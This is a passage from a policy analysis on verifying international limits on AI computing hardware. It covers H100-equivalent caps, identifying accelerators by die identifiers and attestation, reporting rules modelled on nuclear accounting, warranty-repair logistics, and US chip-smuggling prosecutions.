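A cap on capacity has to use H100-equivalents or a similar unit. If it limited the number of accelerators, the example operator could replace all 104,000 with the newer model and have four times the computing power without breaking the rule. The same problem arises with the limits on chip production that Scher and colleagues would allow, which are meant to leave room for replacing ageing chips. Measured by capacity, 1,000 of the newer accelerators can replace 4,000 H100s.

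A total is enough to enforce a cap only if the verifier can trust that departed accelerators no longer belong to the operator. An operator that reported 4,000 H100s as departed but moved them to a secret site would have 4,000 H100-equivalents more than it declared. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty combined limits on warship displacement with inventories of capital ships, and required states to notify one another when they replaced a ship. Listing every accelerator would take far more work than listing ships, but totals by type and a record of departures would serve much the same purpose.

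Inspectors need serial numbers to enforce a ban on diversion, the unreported movement of accelerators to another owner or site. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a state that had 5,000 chips could probably hide the cluster. If inspectors found such a cluster, a list of serial numbers would also help them identify who had last declared its accelerators.

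Limits on training runs depend on how long chips run as well as how many there are. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips have done, lets a verifier check the records, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this task from ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Site totals are useful for compute accounting, but serial lists are more useful for finding hidden chips.

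The accounting may require a very accurate total. Over 90 days, the example operator has:

104,000 × 24 × 90 = 224.6 million H100-hours

Under the assumptions used by Scher and colleagues, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 H100-hours. An operator that left 130 H100s out of its total could complete such a run on them within the quarter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so an error of 130 chips would matter much less for the rules they have in mind.

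The threshold below which a site could declare only a total should therefore depend on the training limit, as the 16-H100 threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues does. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations instead of the draft's 10²⁴, 1,600 H100s would take as long to reach it as 16 would to reach the draft's limit. The threshold would also have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

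If 900 faulty H100s were out of service for 30 days but still counted towards the operator's total, they would leave 648,000 H100-hours unexplained, enough for two runs of 10²⁴ operations each. To show that those accelerators had been idle, the operator would need to record which ones had failed and when, even if it normally declared only a total.

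## Identifying an accelerator after its parts have been replaced

Inspectors can rely on a list of serial numbers only if each number stays with the same accelerator, and after a repair it may not. An accelerator has several identifiers on different parts, and a technician can replace one part and leave the others. Declaration rules therefore have to specify which part determines whether a repaired accelerator counts as the same one. The die is the best choice because it does the computing and has the identifiers that are hardest to change.

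### The identifiers on an accelerator

| Identifier | Where it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic chip ID (ECID) | Fuses in the die | Someone with access to the board's test port |
| Device key | Fuses in the die, on an H100 | Nobody can read the key itself, but a verifier can check that the GPU has it |
| Board serial number | A small memory on the board | The operator, through the driver software |
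| Printed label | The outside of the module | Anyone who can see it |
| Server serial number | A label on the chassis and the server's management system | Anyone near the server, or an administrator working remotely |

The factory writes the ECID while the die is still part of a silicon wafer. Naci Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that the code typically gives the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Test equipment records the code by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore. An inspector can read it without opening the chip's package by connecting an adapter to the JTAG port, a set of four or five pins on the board. This is how the industry standard generally works, but Nvidia may restrict access to the code on the modules it ships.

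An attacker could corrupt an ECID by blowing more fuses. But Cankaya points out that to change it to a chosen value, they would have to strip off the package and rebuild the circuit with an ion beam, and a laboratory might still find traces of the work.

The device key is a secret number that the GPU uses to sign messages. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper for Nvidia, states that the company burns a different private key into each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture. It keeps the matching public key, which lets others check the signatures. The procedure for checking a GPU in this way is called remote attestation, and it has four main steps:

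1. The verifier's software sends the GPU a new random number.
2. The GPU combines this number with measurements of its firmware and hardware settings, and signs the result with a temporary key.
3. The GPU's permanent key certifies the temporary one, and a chain of certificates links the permanent key to Nvidia.
4. Nvidia's attestation service checks the signature and certificates, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with reference values.

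The random number prevents an operator from replaying an old reply. Nvidia also supplies the certificates through a public online service, so a verifier doesn't have to rely on the operator's copy.

A valid reply shows that a particular die is working somewhere, but not that it is in the server the inspector is looking at. An operator could have an empty server forward the random number to a real GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's reply. To rule this out, the inspector would have to control the server's network connections or use a separate machine to test the GPU.

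Attestation also requires more cooperation than reading a label does. The GPU must be in confidential-computing mode, which protects data during processing, and the server must have a processor that supports this mode. According to Intel, the driver must be running on the server that holds the GPU. Nvidia introduced full support for confidential computing with the H100 generation, so older accelerators would probably need another method.

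Confidential-computing mode makes some other identifiers harder to read. Nertney explains that the mode disables the test port and limits the server's management system to anonymous information about the GPU's health. To read the ECID through the test port, an inspector would first have to ask the operator to switch the mode off, which requires a reset.

A key signed by Nvidia doesn't always belong to an accelerator. In the switch systems of its GB200 racks, Nvidia stores some identity keys inside the chip being checked and others in a separate security chip. The key for a switch tray, which connects GPUs, is in the tray's security chip. Replacing that chip would change the key without changing any accelerator. The register should therefore accept only keys known to be stored in the accelerator's own die.

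### Which identifiers survive common repairs

How a repair affects identification depends mainly on where each identifier is stored. The table applies when the repairer does not copy an old serial number to a new board or reuse an old label, and when the module returns to the same server unless the repair involves a new server.

| Repair | ECID and device key | Board serial number and label | Server serial number |
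|---|---|---|---|
| New fan or power part | Same | Same | Same |
| New memory chip on a card with separate memory | Same | Same | Same |
| New package for an H100 with failed memory | New | Same | Same |
| Old die on a new board | Same | New | Same |
| Whole-module exchange | New | New | Same |
| New server chassis | Same | Same | New |

On a card with separate memory chips, a technician can replace one and leave the GPU die in place. An H100's memory, however, is in the same package as the die. Replacing one stack of that memory is hardly practical outside a packaging plant, so a repairer would normally replace the whole package, including the die. The board could keep its serial number even though the part that does the computing was new.

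Some memory faults in H100-generation GPUs can be repaired without new parts. Nvidia can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses during the tests that precede a warranty return, after which the GPU returns to normal service. The repair leaves all the GPU's identifiers unchanged but alters the measurements that attestation checks. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 don't recognise the new measurements as legitimate, so a properly repaired GPU can fail attestation. A verifier should therefore check the device's identity separately from its configuration and shouldn't treat every failed attestation as a sign that the GPU has been swapped.

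### Tying each entry to the die

If a declaration identifies each accelerator by its die, the operator can update the board and server when they change. Each entry would give the die's identifier, followed by the current board serial number, server and site. Suppose an H100's board fails, a repairer moves the working die to a new board, and the operator installs that board in another server. The operator would change the board and server in the existing entry. If the declaration identified accelerators by board serial number, the same repair would look like one accelerator leaving and another arriving.

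The opposite repair, putting a new die on an old board, is more serious because a list based on board numbers does not change, although one die has left and another has arrived. An operator could exploit this by removing 50 working dies from their boards, putting 50 dead ones in their place, and selling the working dies. Inspectors who relied on board serial numbers would still find all 50 accelerators present. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not expose the substitution, because broken accelerators still count under it. With a list based on dies, the operator would at least have to explain why inspectors could not read 50 of them.

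Moving dies takes skilled work and special equipment, so most smugglers would probably change a sticker instead. But published proposals don't specify which identifier to use, and an operator could comply with the register that Scher and colleagues propose by listing only the numbers printed on its boards.

A die identifier doesn't have to be impossible to alter, as long as tampering leaves signs an inspector can find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware used to enforce AI rules should be tamper-evident in this way, and nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. The fuses in a die come close to being tamper-evident, but an ordinary printed label does not, since someone can peel it off and put it on another machine.

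The board and server numbers are still useful because they help technicians find the accelerator, and the operator's repair tickets and invoices will probably use them. If the operator reads the die's identifier when an accelerator arrives and records it with the board number, the two sets of records can be matched later. Doing this for the first time across a fleet of 104,000 accelerators would be a large job, but software could collect many of the identifiers from running servers.

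### Modules with several dies, dead dies and new labels

It would be simpler to make one entry for each GPU package, listing all its compute dies, than to count each die as an accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs have two compute dies in one package, and AMD's MI300X has eight. Counting dies would give a GB200 NVL72 rack 144 accelerators, although Nvidia sells it as a system with 72. An ordinary repair would not replace one die in a package without the others, so they should stay together. A GB200 board carries two GPU packages, and each should have its own entry.

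A working die taken from a failed board should keep its existing entry, as it would after an official repair. But the operator may already have reported the accelerator as scrapped because its board failed, so the verifier should ask what happened to the die before closing the entry, as salvage rules would also require. If a die from a closed entry is later found on a new board, the register will show who last declared it. The register will also show this for modules from the Shenzhen shops that repair smuggled Nvidia accelerators, provided that someone eventually reads the die.

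A die that won't power on is harder to identify. Attestation needs a running driver, and the test port works only if the relevant circuits still have power. Such failures may account for many replacements, as they did on Delta. The operator can identify a dead accelerator by its board number if the operator recorded which die was on the board while both were working. That record is good evidence that the operator once had the die, but it can't rule out that the die was later swapped. The verifier could mark the entry as unconfirmed until the maker or a laboratory examines the die.

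A refurbished accelerator may work well and still have a misleading label. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer described two H100s with "warranty void if removed" stickers over a screw. The buyer had not seen these stickers on factory-sealed cards and wondered whether the cards were counterfeit or refurbished. The only test suggested in reply was attestation, which requires a compatible server, the right software and confidential-computing mode.

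Attestation could show that the dies were genuine, but not whether the cards had been refurbished or who had owned them. The buyer would need records from the maker or earlier owners for that. A register that identified cards by their dies could supply part of this history if every owner had declared the dies, even if the cards had been given new labels.

### Relabelling and dummy servers in US prosecutions

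US prosecutors have described several attempts to hide accelerators by changing what inspectors see on the outside. In one case, part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

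Prosecutors allege that people working for another defendant, Fanyue Gong, replaced Nvidia's labels at several US warehouses with ones bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers allegedly described the GPUs as generic computer parts. According to Commerce Department investigators cited by The Wire China, Gong directed the work in a group chat with 20 to 30 members and told workers to cover Nvidia's barcodes as well as its name. Covering a barcode makes a GPU harder to match to a sales record but doesn't change the die, so investigators who seized one of these GPUs could probably still have identified it electronically.

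A larger case involved entire fake servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be their final user. The defendants allegedly had servers sent to China in unmarked boxes and staged thousands of non-working replicas where the originals were supposed to be. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but press reports identify it as Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant.

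The manufacturer's compliance team checked the buyer's stock in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If each server was supposed to contain eight accelerators, the count covered 16,856 accelerators that were allegedly no longer there. The indictment, as reported by KEYT, alleges that one auditor didn't inspect the warehouse and that Sun sent the auditor photos and videos of the dummies while the auditor was being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense.

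The dummy servers were used again for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attaching them to the dummy servers and their boxes. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

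Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The counts include conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' article of the same title. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large, so the charges against them are unproven.

Inspectors who compared the stickers with a list of server serial numbers could have found every entry correct. Asking for the identifiers of a few dies would have been a much better test, because the non-working replicas could not have produced valid replies. But the servers were supposedly in storage, so it would have seemed normal for them to be off. To run this test, the inspectors would have had to choose some boxes themselves and have the machines started, or test the modules in a server they had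 brought.

Remote checks would be easier to evade in such a warehouse. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that video inspections are easier to stage than visits, partly because AI can generate false footage. A cheaper method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange signals with trusted servers, but it reveals little about chips in transit or storage. Avellar suggests using this method for a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

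### Protecting the factory's record of dies

An inspector who finds an undeclared accelerator can trace it by its die identifier only if a reliable record of the die exists. Cankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI dies, protect its production records with a cryptographic fingerprint so that an insider cannot delete a diverted chip from them without anyone noticing.

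The method uses a Merkle tree. TSMC would run each die's record through a hash function, which turns data into a short code that changes completely if any part of the data changes. It would then combine the codes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until only one code, the root, remained. TSMC would keep the records secret but publish a new root whenever it added a batch of dies. Web browsers already rely on Merkle trees to detect improperly issued website certificates.

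If an inspector later read the ECID of a smuggled accelerator, TSMC could disclose that die's record and the codes needed to connect it to the published root. For a tree of just over a million dies, this would take 20 codes:

log₂ 1,048,576 = 20

The inspector would recompute the root and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the record was in TSMC's archive when the company published the root and had not changed since. TSMC would probably need to add a secret random value to each record before hashing it, because ECIDs follow a pattern and someone who received the 20 codes might otherwise be able to guess a neighbouring die's identifier and confirm it.

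The root would not prove that the record was true or complete when TSMC published the root. Cankaya considers falsification of the archive from the start a contrived threat, because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had a strong reason to want it. Early publication therefore helps, since a root that predates a dispute is harder to dismiss as a response to political pressure. But China might not regard a Taiwanese company as neutral, and the root would not cover dies made by other manufacturers.

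TSMC's archive also would not show where a die went. It might include records of many dies that failed testing and never became accelerators, so the number of records would be only an upper limit on the number of accelerators. Packaging firms, Nvidia and server makers would have to link the dies to modules and buyers. Cankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain would sign the ECID when it passed the chip on.

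The proposal depends on TSMC having a complete archive of die identifiers, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Cankaya writes that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood", which is less certain than the title suggests. He infers this because the ECID standard is more than ten years old and a chipmaker needs to track its dies to find manufacturing faults. But TSMC could track dies without storing their identifiers permanently or in a form that outsiders could use, so a verifier would first have to ask the company what it has kept.

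## Reporting changes: which events, in what form, how soon

A verifier who can recognise an accelerator by its die still needs to know when it moves, breaks or changes owner. The holder can report these events in change reports, which are dated entries recording that a particular accelerator has joined a declared stock, left it or changed status within it. The holder could instead refile its complete list at every update, but weekly lists from the example operator would total 5.4 million lines a year (104,000 lines × 52 weeks), nearly all repeated from the previous week.

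### Events and fields

Every change report needs the accelerator's die identifier, board serial number and chip type, the holder and site, the event and its date, and the date and author of the report. For most events, the report needs a few more fields. A warranty return report, for example, needs the return-merchandise authorization (RMA) number, which the maker issues before it accepts a faulty unit.

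| Event | Effect on the register | Extra fields |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Opens an entry | Sender, shipping reference |
| Installed | Status becomes "installed" | Server and position |
| Moved to spares | Status becomes "spare" | Storage room |
| Failed but kept | Status becomes "failed"; stock unchanged | Symptoms, storage room |
| Sent for repair | Location changes; entry stays open | Repairer, RMA number, expected arrival |
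| Returned | Location changes back | Work done, any new board number |
| Exchanged | Closes one entry and opens another | Both die identifiers, RMA number |
| Sold | Closes the seller's entry | Buyer, destination, shipping date |
| Destroyed | Closes the entry | Method, witness, certificate number |
| Lost | Status becomes "missing"; entry stays open | Last confirmed sighting, circumstances |
| Found | Reopens an entry or opens a new one | Place, finder, earlier entry if any |

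Failure changes an accelerator's status but doesn't remove it from the stock. A failed H100 is still in the building, and it may work again after a reset or on a new board. If reporting a failure removed an accelerator from the declaration, an operator could hide working ones by calling them broken, and inspectors would have no reason to look for them.

Suppose one of the example operator's installed H100s fails on 3 March. A technician puts in a spare the same day, and the operator reports the failed accelerator as failed but kept and the spare as installed. On 5 March the operator sends the failed module to the maker. The replacement arrives on 24 March, and the operator reports an exchange, which closes the failed module's entry and adds the new module to the spares. That makes four entries in all, and the total stays at 104,000 throughout, as long as it includes the accelerator that is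 away at the maker.

In the quarter described at the start, the operator sent 900 accelerators to the maker and received 850 replacements. If the operator reported these events, the register would show 850 exchanges and 50 accelerators still away, so the verifier could ask about those 50. If a repairer returns a module on its old board but with a new die, the operator should report an exchange.

### What to borrow from nuclear accounting

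The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model safeguards agreement works in much the same way. A state files an initial report on all its nuclear material, then must report each change within 30 days after the end of the month in which it happened. It accounts separately for each facility or part of a facility, and must keep records from which the book inventory (the amount that should be present) can be calculated at any time. If the state suspects a loss above an agreed limit, it must send a special report "without delay".

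The IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017) gives each kind of change a two-letter code, such as SF for an export, LA for an accidental loss and GA for material found unexpectedly. An entry that corrects an earlier one must identify it by report and entry number. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the agency also keeps a record of every change to the accounts. A chip register needs the same protection, because an operator that could overwrite old entries could erase the record of an accelerator it had sold.

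Material that an operator considers irrecoverable is similar to a failed accelerator. The operator can move it to "retained waste" under code TW, which deletes it from the inventory even though it stays in storage at the facility. If someone later takes it out of storage for processing or shipment, code FW returns it to the inventory. A chip register should include an equivalent of FW but keep failed accelerators listed, because repairers can revive many of them and the register should show where they are in the meantime.

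The model's allowance for measurement error also fits chips badly. Some nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, and the agency expects their books to differ somewhat from a physical count because no measurement is exact. It normally expects no difference at facilities where the material stays in separate items. Accelerators are separate items, so a holder can't blame measurement error for a missing one.

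Accelerators also lose their value quickly. Scher and colleagues put a chip's life cycle at typically only a few years, so a two-month reporting delay takes up a noticeable part of it. A stolen accelerator is ready to use once someone installs it in a suitable server, whereas most civil nuclear material would need further processing before use in a weapon. A reporting deadline that is adequate for uranium may therefore be too long for chips.

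The US system for tracking hazardous radioactive sources is a closer match, because the sources are sealed items with serial numbers. The rule that introduced the reports, published in the Federal Register (2006), required manufacturers to give each tracked source a unique serial number, and licensees to file an initial inventory and check it against the system every year. Under the current text, in the eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, a licensee that makes, transfers, receives, disassembles or disposes of a source must report it by the close of the next business day. The sender names the recipient and estimates the arrival date, and the recipient files its own report. A licensee must correct an error or missed report within five business days of discovering it.

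These deadlines would suit chips better than the nuclear ones, but the list of events is too short. It doesn't require holders to report when a radioactive source stops being useful, probably because a source weakens at a known rate and the reports give its strength on a stated date. An accelerator usually keeps most of its speed until it fails, so the holder has to report the failure.

Recipients may need more than a day to report. A US rule on stored spent fuel, also in the eCFR, gives the sender until the next working day but the recipient ten days after the material arrives. Ten days would give an operator time to start up new accelerators and read the identifiers from their dies. Until then, the operator could enter the identifiers from the sender's packing list. Nuclear facilities similarly report a delivery at the weight the shipper declared, then file a separate adjustment if their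 own measurement differs.

### How far a declaration falls behind

The number of changes missing from a declaration depends on the size of the fleet, how fast it changes and how often the holder files an update. If a fleet has *N* accelerators, a fraction *r* of them changes each year, and the holder files every *T* days, then:

unreported changes just before an update = *N* × *r* × *T* ÷ 365

A declaration has no unreported changes immediately after an update. If changes happen at a steady rate, the number of unreported changes then grows linearly until the next update, so on average it is half the maximum.

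For the example operator's 100,000 installed H100s, with updates every 90 days and 9% failing each year:

100,000 × 0.09 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 2,220

The 9% is the Llama 3 interruption rate, used here as a cautious allowance for all failures, including those fixed by repair. A planned refresh can matter more than failures. If the operator replaced a fifth of its accelerators each year, about 4,930 replacements would be missing from the declaration just before each update.

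| Days between updates | Failures at 9% a year: maximum (average) | Replacements at 20% a year: maximum (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2,220 (1,110) | 4,930 (2,470) |
| 30 | 740 (370) | 1,640 (820) |
| 7 | 173 (86) | 384 (192) |

These gaps would make inspections harder. Suppose the maker has exchanged every module that failed since the last update, and an inspector picks 100 entries at random from the operator's list of 104,000. Just before a 90-day update, about two of the 100 accelerators would be missing for an innocent reason. With weekly updates, the inspector would find about one accelerator missing for this reason in every six samples of 100, and could reasonably investigate each case.

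The formula assumes a steady rate, which is reasonable for failures in a large fleet but not for a refresh. An operator that did its whole year's refresh in one 90-day period could have 20,000 unreported replacements by the end, four times the figure in the table. The formula also covers only changes that the operator intends to report. An operator hiding a diversion will leave it out however often it has to file.

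Delays in filing add to the gap. If the holder sends each report *L* days after the period it covers, then:

maximum = *N* × *r* × (*T* + *L*) ÷ 365

average = *N* × *r* × (*T* ÷ 2 + *L*) ÷ 365

Under the nuclear rule, *T* is about 30 days and *L* can be as much as 30. A state that always filed on the last permitted day would be 45 days behind on average, the same as one that sent an up-to-date register every 90 days. For the example fleet, either schedule would leave about 1,110 failures unreported on average. The maximum would be about 1,480 under the nuclear rule and 2,220 under the 90-day schedule. About 25 of the operator's H100s would fail each day, so filing by the next business day would keep the number of unreported failures below 100 even after an ordinary weekend.

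Moving an accelerator from the server room to the spares shelf doesn't change who holds it, so a monthly report would normally be enough, unless the rules limit how long accelerators may run. Sales, repair shipments and arrivals should be reported by the next day, with up to ten days for the recipient. A loss should be reported at once, because a search is most likely to succeed if it starts soon.

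### Fourteen days' notice for a failed module

The draft by Scher and colleagues instead requires a state to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international. The technical body must approve the transfer before it goes ahead, and inspectors may watch. The technical body would therefore know in advance about every transfer that follows the rules, and only changes within a site, such as failures, would have to wait for the 90-day register.

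Requiring two weeks' notice is reasonable for a large planned movement. An operator that is selling 1,500 H100s or replacing a fifth of its fleet will have arranged it weeks earlier, and the notice gives inspectors time to travel to the site and check the identifiers before the accelerators leave.

Failures happen without such warning. A technician could presumably swap a failed module for a spare the same day, since a move within one building doesn't look like a transfer, though the draft doesn't define the word. But sending the failed module to the maker would be a transfer, and so would delivering its replacement. The draft makes an exception for emergency transfers only "for safety or security reasons", which doesn't cover a stalled training job.

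The cost of waiting depends largely on how many spares the operator has. At 9% a year, the number of failed H100s waiting out the notice period at any time would be:

100,000 × 0.09 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 345

Covering for them would tie up spares worth nearly $11 million, at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The example operator could absorb this because it has 4,000 spares. If the maker could not give notice of the replacement until the faulty unit had arrived, the two waiting periods would run one after the other, and about 690 H100s would be waiting. A small operator with three eight-module servers and no spares would be worse off. If its job needed all eight modules in a server, one failure could put a third of its H100s out of use for at least two weeks.

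The technical body would also have to handle about 18,000 approvals a year for a single company, because each of the operator's 25 daily failures would lead to two transfers, one out and one back. The draft presumes approval for transfers between members, which makes refusals unlikely. But it sets no deadline for the decision, so the wait could be longer than the fourteen-day minimum.

Exempting repairs from reporting altogether would be a mistake, because an operator that sends out hundreds of boxes of faulty modules every quarter could smuggle working accelerators in some of them. Advance notice lets inspectors open a box before it leaves, whereas from a report filed afterwards they can only learn that it has gone.

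The two halves of an exchange don't need the same treatment, however. The operator needs the replacement urgently but has no use for the failed module. If the maker is willing to ship the replacement first, the rules could let it arrive at once and keep the notice period only for the failed module's departure. Baker suggests a similar rule for sites in general, with a minimum period between receiving accelerators and shipping them, so that an operator can't always tell inspectors that the ones they asked for have just left. Holding failed modules for such a period would require little more than storage space.

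### Standing approvals, batches and thresholds

The technical body could approve a repair route for a year at a time instead of approving every repair shipment. The approval would name the operator's site, the repair depot and the carrier, and limit how many accelerators could be away at once. The operator would report each departure by the next business day and the depot would confirm each arrival within ten days, so an accelerator that never arrived would soon show up as an unmatched departure report. The draft would probably need a small amendment to allow this, because its notice period applies to each planned transfer.

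The limit is hard to set. With 9,000 failures a year and a 30-day turnaround, about 740 accelerators would be away for repair at any time, so a limit of 1,000 would leave some room for bad months. But if only 1% of the fleet failed each year, about 80 would be away, and the operator could divert 900 more along the same route without reaching the limit. The technical body should base the limit on the operator's own repair record and lower it if failures turn out to be rare. The technical body would also depend on the depot to confirm arrivals honestly, so an independent depot, or one run by the maker, would be safer than one belonging to the operator.

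Batch reports would reduce the paperwork. Nuclear operators may report changes in a consolidated list, and under the US rule on radioactive sources a single report can cover many items and transactions. The example operator could send one file a week listing about 173 exchanges. The file should still give the die identifiers for each exchange. The nuclear rules let operators combine small amounts, such as laboratory samples, into a single change, but the verifier could not tell from a line reading "173 H100s exchanged" which accelerators had gone.

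Batching doesn't shorten the wait and can lengthen it. If the operator sent its advance notices once a week, a failed module would wait an extra three or four days on average before the 14 days began. Batches are therefore more useful for reports made after the event, alongside a standing approval.

The rules could remove the wait for small shipments by requiring advance notice only above a certain size, say 16 H100-equivalents, where the draft starts to regulate clusters. An operator could avoid giving notice by splitting a large sale into shipments of 15, much as it could keep its buyers off the register.

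Nuclear rules deal with the same trick by adding shipments together. Under the IAEA's additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency wider access to information, a state must report exports of more than ten tonnes of uranium for non-nuclear purposes. According to the IAEA's handbook, smaller successive exports also count once they total more than ten tonnes in a year. Iceland's version, published by urlausnir.is, adds up only exports to the same state, so an exporter could stay below the limit by splitting the material among several countries. A chip rule should add up everything a holder sends out in a year, whoever receives it, because a seller could otherwise use a different shell company for each box.

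With such a running total, the example operator would pass 16 within a day from its failures alone, so the threshold would not help it. Excluding exchanges that the maker has confirmed would lower the total, since only 50 of the 900 accelerators sent to the maker in the example quarter were not replaced. But those 50 and the 1,500 sold would still far exceed 16, so an operator of this size would need a standing approval. The threshold is more useful to small holders. One with 24 H100s could expect about one replacement a year at most, and could send a failed module away the same day without coming near the limit.

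## Recording accelerators sent away for repair, at home and abroad

A failed module can pass through several parties before its repair is finished, and the sender often gets a different module back. A verifier has to understand manufacturers' return terms to know who should list each module on a given day.

### From diagnosis to replacement

The operator first has to show that the accelerator is at fault. In *RMA Process* (2023), a guide for data-centre GPUs, Nvidia asks for a driver log and the results of a program that tests the GPU's processing and memory. If the program finds no fault or can't run, Nvidia asks for evidence that the problem moves with the board. It recommends that technicians refit the suspect GPU, try a good one in its place and, if possible, test the suspect one in another machine. These tests may leave two GPUs in different servers from those declared. The operator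 should correct both positions when it reports the failure.

The operator then opens a support case. According to Nvidia, a return can start only after one of its engineers confirms that the hardware is covered by the support contract and needs replacing. Nvidia then issues the RMA number, which must accompany the returned unit.

Many operators have to return faulty accelerators through another company. Under Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support* terms, a customer with a faulty GPU must arrange the return through the server's manufacturer. Compute Law Blog's *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* names Dell, HPE and Supermicro as manufacturers that set their own warranty terms. A module could therefore travel from the operator to the server maker and then to Nvidia, and the register would need an entry for each leg.

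Nvidia also sells complete servers under its own DGX brand. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) let the company decide whether to replace a part or the full product. A DGX H100 contains eight GPUs, so a customer who returns a whole server under one RMA number could send away seven working accelerators along with the faulty one. The return report should list every accelerator in the server.

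Nvidia may repair or replace the unit, and may use new or refurbished parts or units to do so. If it can do neither, it refunds the price or issues a credit. The operator should then close the entry with the credit note as evidence, because no replacement will arrive to match the unit sent away.

### Advance replacement

Under the DGX terms, Nvidia ships a replacement by the next business day after it approves a return, and it may do so before the customer sends back the faulty unit (called "advance replacement"). Customers who pay for faster service can get the replacement within about four hours.

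The customer has ten days from delivery of the replacement to hand the faulty unit to the carrier. If the customer misses this deadline, Nvidia treats the replacement as a purchase and charges the current list price, unless it has agreed in writing to extend the deadline or let the customer keep the old unit.

The terms don't state when either module changes owner. The operator presumably owns the faulty module at least until the carrier collects it. The operator's right to keep the replacement without paying seems to depend on handing over the faulty module. The table follows an invented exchange in which module A fails and Nvidia sends module B.

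| Day | Event | Probable owners | Operator's entry | Operator's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nvidia approves the return | A: operator; B: Nvidia | A is "failed" | 104,000 |
| 1 | Nvidia ships B | A: operator; B: Nvidia | None | 104,000 |
| 3 | B arrives | A: operator; B: unclear | B received, linked to A by RMA number | 104,001 |
| 9 | Carrier collects A | A: unclear; B: operator | A is "sent for repair" | 104,001 |
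| 14 | Depot confirms that A has arrived | A: Nvidia; B: operator | Exchange complete, A's entry closed | 104,000 |

The sender of a module should keep declaring it until the recipient confirms its arrival. This rule is better than declaring by ownership if the contract leaves ownership unclear for days at a time. Under this rule, Nvidia would list B until day 3, and the operator would list A until day 14.

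The operator should file two linked reports, one when B arrives and one when the depot confirms A, because it has to list both modules for eleven days. An exchange report that closes one entry and opens another at the same moment doesn't suit this sequence.

### Double counting and modules in transit

The operator's total of 104,001 is correct while it still lists both modules, but its list of installed accelerators may be wrong. If a technician puts B in A's slot and nobody changes A's status from "installed", the register will show nine modules in an eight-module server. If the operator declares only working capacity, this error adds an H100 that can't run to its declaration. The total becomes wrong if A stays on the operator's list after the depot has added A to its own list.

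The example operator returned 900 modules in a quarter. If it received every replacement in advance and took the full ten days to send back the old module, the number of slots with two modules would be, on average:

900 × 10 ÷ 90 = 100

The opposite error occurs when the sender removes a module on the day it leaves and the depot adds it on the day it arrives. A would then be on neither list during its five days in transit. With 900 returns a quarter, about 50 modules would be missing from every declaration at any time (900 × 5 ÷ 90). If one never reached the depot, neither company's records would show a problem.

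Keeping the sender's entry open prevents this gap, but a dishonest operator could then list a module as "sent for repair" indefinitely. Each entry needs a closing date, after which an unreturned unit counts as a discrepancy. For advance replacement, 30 days after B arrives would be reasonable, allowing ten days to hand A over, ten for the journey and ten for the depot to confirm its arrival. If the depot hasn't confirmed A by then, the operator has to produce the module or the carrier's receipt, or report A as lost. If the operator produces a receipt, the verifier would direct its questions to the carrier and the depot instead.

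When the maker is supposed to repair and return the same unit, there is no replacement delivery from which to count the closing date. The closing date could instead be the repairer's expected return date plus a short margin, but no later than 90 days after the unit is sent away. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 90 days between registers. At that interval, an accelerator listed as away for the same repair in two successive registers would have reached the limit.

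If Nvidia extends the ten-day deadline, the operator should attach Nvidia's letter and enter the new closing date. If Nvidia lets the operator keep A, or the operator misses the deadline and pays for B, A's status should become "failed but kept", and the stock stays at 104,001. The verifier should look closely at operators that often keep failed modules. They would be acquiring accelerators through the warranty system, at perhaps $31,000 each if the list price is close to the 2025 price of an H100, and some of the "failed" modules might work.

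### Which country should list an accelerator under repair

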